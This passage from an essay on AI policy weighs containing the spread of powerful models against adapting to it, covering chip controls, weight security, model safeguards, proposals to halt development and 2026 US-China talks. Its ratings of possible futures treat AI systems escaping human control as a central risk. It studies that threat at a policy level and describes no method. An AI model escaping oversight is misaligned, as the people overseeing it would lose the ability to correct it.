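She therefore recommends treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could train the companies that run water and power systems, add the newest AI models to defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. To prepare for engineered diseases, they could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, develop vaccines that work on many pathogens, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in either field.

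She supports some limits but objects to those meant to last indefinitely. She approves of companies keeping new models private for a while, which lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start before the capability arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion but are more hostile to limits. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation and concentrate on resilience, which covers reducing both the chance that a shock causes harm and the severity of any harm. Many of the measures they list, such as early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whatever happens to AI. They admit that others, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed.

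They argue, in part, that an attacker needs much more than a model. Someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from an AI model still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply tacit knowledge. Governments can make each of these steps harder, which also hinders attackers who don't use AI.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) is more conciliatory, calling adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do. This conclusion seems more natural, because a government can screen DNA orders and delay a model's release at the same time. The two policies compete only for money and attention, and the delay makes it more likely that screening will be ready in time.

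A government may fail to prepare, however. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that restricting an AI company may take only an order from the president, while resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and utilities. They think the American government is bad at this kind of work and that its record on resilience so far is poor. They argue that it should improve, which is sensible advice but weak grounds for expecting the work to be done in time. Even ready-made defences can go unused. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that it is hard to make sure users install software patches.

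### How much a delay is worth

A small calculation shows when a limit helps. Suppose a leading company's model becomes able to break into hospital networks, and hospitals need 12 months to secure them. If open-weight models catch up after 5 months, the hospitals are exposed for 7 months. A limit that adds 4 months to the lag cuts the exposure to 3 months, and one that adds 10 months ends it. In general:

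exposure = time defenders need − (lag + delay from the limit)

If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. The last column of the table assumes a 2% chance of a serious attack in each exposed month. That figure is invented, but it helps compare the cases.

| Situation | Months exposed | Chance of at least one serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 | 13% |
| Limit adds 4 months | 3 | 6% |
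| Limit adds 10 months | 0 | 0% |
| Limit adds 4 months, but hospitals start 4 months late | 7 | 13% |
| Any limit, but hospitals wait until the capability has spread | 12 | 22% |
| No defence is possible, no limit, over ten years | 115 | 90% |
| No defence is possible, limit adds 4 months, over ten years | 111 | 89% |

Using a limit to gain time doesn't help if nobody uses the time to prepare. If hospital managers hear that the danger is further off and start preparing four months later, they are exposed for as long as they would have been without the limit. If they wait until attackers have the capability, they are exposed for the full 12 months, however long the limit delayed it.

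When no defence is possible, a four-month delay gives people four safe months but hardly changes the chance of an attack over ten years. Only a limit that lasts as long as the danger would change that chance much.

Forecasting can reduce exposure as much as a limit does. Hospitals that begin work four months before the capability appears are exposed for three months, the same as under a four-month limit, and nobody loses access to a model. But the hospitals have to trust the forecast enough to spend money on it, and they waste that money if the forecast is wrong.

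A limit can also slow the defenders. Suppose the companies that secure hospitals lose access to the best models too, so the work takes 15 months instead of 12. The four-month limit then leaves hospitals exposed for 6 months, barely better than no limit. If the work takes 17 months, they are exposed for 8 months and would be safer without the limit. This is a good reason to let defenders use a model before the public gets it, as companies do in a staged release.

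The calculation so far covers a single capability. Toner worries about several new threats arriving close together, and says she doesn't like humanity's chances in that case. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, each takes 12 months to defend against, and the same people must finish work on one before starting the next. The first leaves hospitals exposed for 7 months, the second for 13 and the third for 19. Limits that delay the spread of each capability by four months reduce these figures to 3, 9 and 15, but the backlog keeps growing. If new capabilities appeared only once a year, each would leave hospitals exposed for 7 months and there would be no backlog. When AI is advancing very fast, slowing the leaders may therefore do more good than holding back the followers.

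### Keep the most dangerous abilities from terrorists

Governments can deter each other with threats of retaliation, but a terrorist group may not care. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to limit what such groups can do. They think rival powers could cooperate on this, since neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists can make a pathogen. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure weapons material in Russia for much the same reason.

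Their plan has three parts. First, governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks, and switch itself off in a forbidden country.

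Second, companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues do not aim to secure the weights against a superpower, because they think that would take years and drive away talented staff, many of them Chinese nationals. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Third, companies would build safeguards into the models they rent out. A model would refuse dangerous requests, filters would check its answers, and virologists would have to prove their identity before asking about pathogens. Kembery compares this access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Customers could use the model without getting enough information to make a modified copy.

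Hendrycks and colleagues expect each measure to fail sometimes, so they rely on several. If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of attackers, fewer than 1% get past all three. But the safeguards on a rented model are not fully independent, because all of them can fail at once if somebody publishes the weights. The ban on releasing certain models is therefore probably the most important part of the plan, and it needs the agreement of every country with a company that can train such a model.

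The chip controls are weaker against terrorists than against governments. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests, and infer that restricting chips substantially limits rogue actors. The correlation doesn't establish this, because reaching a given score takes less computing power each year. As Toner says, export controls are useless for preventing anyone from putting eight chips in a basement. They are much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

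Toner presents the plan as an attempt to prevent spread indefinitely, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. So both sides want to delay spread and then adapt to it, but they disagree about how long the delay can last and how much intrusion it justifies.

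That disagreement may depend on the threat. Companies can repair software within months of learning about a flaw, so a short delay in releasing a hacking model could be enough. Developing and distributing new vaccines could take years, and a delay that long would require stricter rules that more countries obeyed.

### Act before the capability exists

If nobody can recall a model after its release, the last reliable chance to control it is before release. The premise Mechanize uses to recommend speed can therefore just as easily support a ban on development.

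The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this line of thought in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear explosions were easy to produce with simple materials. With so many people able to destroy a city, a few probably would, and ordinary policing could not stop them all.

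Although Bostrom also proposed the technological completion conjecture, he thinks people can influence the order in which capabilities arrive. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Drago makes a similar point against Mechanize when he writes that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. This approach requires people to foresee the danger, and Drago admits that it also takes a great deal of money and effort.

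In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI apply the case for early action to AI. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop AI development on demand. They hope governments will then use it to halt development worldwide, possibly for decades. Their ratings of four possible futures show what worries them.

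| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to lead the world | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and someone who doubts that AI systems will escape control would fill in the first column differently. That column matters most to the argument. Limiting spread lowers the risk of misuse in the American project, but Peter Barnett and Scher still consider the project unacceptably dangerous because a single developer could lose control of its AI systems. Toner excludes loss of control from her case for adaptation because people have little experience with machines more capable than themselves.

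They are also pessimistic about preparing for misuse, at least in biology, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, the hospital example with no possible defence applies, and a delay of a few months achieves very little.

In 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty for a halt, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The restriction on research is the most intrusive part, but it is hard to leave out because better software would otherwise bring forbidden capabilities within the limit on training runs after a few years.

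The obvious objection is that a halt requires governments to cooperate, and spread is likely because they don't. If they cannot agree to delay the release of some models, they are unlikely to agree to stop building better ones. Peter Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be difficult to bring about and is not a complete strategy. But only a few companies can train the most capable models, and their data centres are large and visible, so stopping them would be easier than controlling the millions of people who might later download a model. It would still be hard, because those companies and their governments also have the most to gain by continuing.

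Hendrycks and colleagues describe a way to slow the leaders in AI without a treaty. They expect states to spy on any rival project that seems about to gain a decisive advantage, and to sabotage it if necessary, starting with hidden cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state might hold back from seeking such an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they recommend inspections to make it safer.

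The threat works only while projects remain visible and vulnerable. Peter Barnett and Scher doubt that they always will, and rate the risk of war as high. A government could also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a dangerous one and attack it. The standoff may restrain large states, but it does little to stop a small group from using a model that is already released.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, expects AI to spread and still supports limits on it. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he argues that technologies spread by default and that containing them looks impossible, but that humanity has to make it possible. His proposals include outside audits, international agreements and using bottlenecks such as chip production to gain time.

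This is consistent, because "by default" describes what happens when nobody makes an effort. Water carries disease by default, for example, but cities prevent this by treating it. The argument is weak where it moves from saying containment is necessary to saying it is possible, because needing a solution is a good reason to look for one but not evidence that one exists.

### What limits cost

Even a limit that works can do harm. If only a few companies may build powerful models, they gain power over customers, competitors and perhaps governments. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about dependence on a single product. In the 2000s, so many people used Microsoft Windows that one flaw could expose computers worldwide to the same worm. Applications built on one AI model would likewise share its flaws. Outside researchers would also find it harder to study the safety of models that only company employees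 can examine.

Kembery takes the worry about concentrated power seriously but questions the claim that publishing models "democratises" AI. He argues that democracy is a way of making decisions, and that a population could vote to restrict a dangerous tool. Most people can't train or modify a model, so they might gain more from taxes on AI companies than from a free download. This is a fair reply about wealth, but it is less reassuring about political power, because a company that controls an essential technology may be able to influence the people who set its taxes.

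Some limits also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They consider export controls on chips modest. Requiring a licence for every capable model would be far more extraordinary, and they fear that governments would move toward such measures as each milder rule failed. They see an early sign of this in the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

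Governments don't always keep escalating, though. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have criminalised publishing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. Restrictions on encryption also ended. But Kapoor and Narayanan say that dynamite attacks helped expand government surveillance. A rule with an expiry date would make escalation harder, since officials would have to argue for the rule again.

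Delay also does harm. If an AI model could help researchers find a treatment a year sooner, keeping it from them for a year means that some patients die who would have lived. The amount of harm depends heavily on the kind of limit. A ban on publishing the weights of one model still lets hospitals and laboratories rent it, while a worldwide halt postpones every benefit of better models. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize count these benefits but say very little about the harm that faster development might do, so their comparison is incomplete.

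If a limit adds ten months in the hospital example, the first seven are enough to remove all the danger. The last three have drawbacks but no benefit, unless the hospitals need longer than planned. Ideally, a limit would end when the defences were ready rather than on a fixed date. But the companies that profit from a limit, and the officials who run it, may find reasons to keep it.

These considerations cannot yet be weighed precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. DNA screening easily meets this standard, but a permanent ban on open-weight models does not. Temporarily delaying the release of one very dangerous model is harder to classify,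 because releasing it is also a gamble and, unlike a delay, cannot be reversed.

### Agreements and proposals in 2026

In September 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks about advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first meeting would be held by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the talks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

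Neither measure restricts what a company may build or publish. A warning channel could still help countries adapt, because a country that learns about an attack early has more time to prepare for the next one. The talks only slightly weaken the claim that rivals never cooperate on AI, since sharing a warning is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up an advantage. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

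The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. These measures may make accidents at the companies less likely. They do little to limit spread, apart from any improvement in security against theft, and they don't bind developers that haven't signed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

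The proposal to coordinate speed is the most relevant to spread, and its effects would be mixed. If the leading companies slow down and their followers do not, the followers catch up sooner. But new dangerous capabilities would also appear less often, giving defenders a better chance of dealing with one before the next arrives. The leading companies would have to use their lead to help defenders, and to persuade or oblige the followers to slow down before they caught up.
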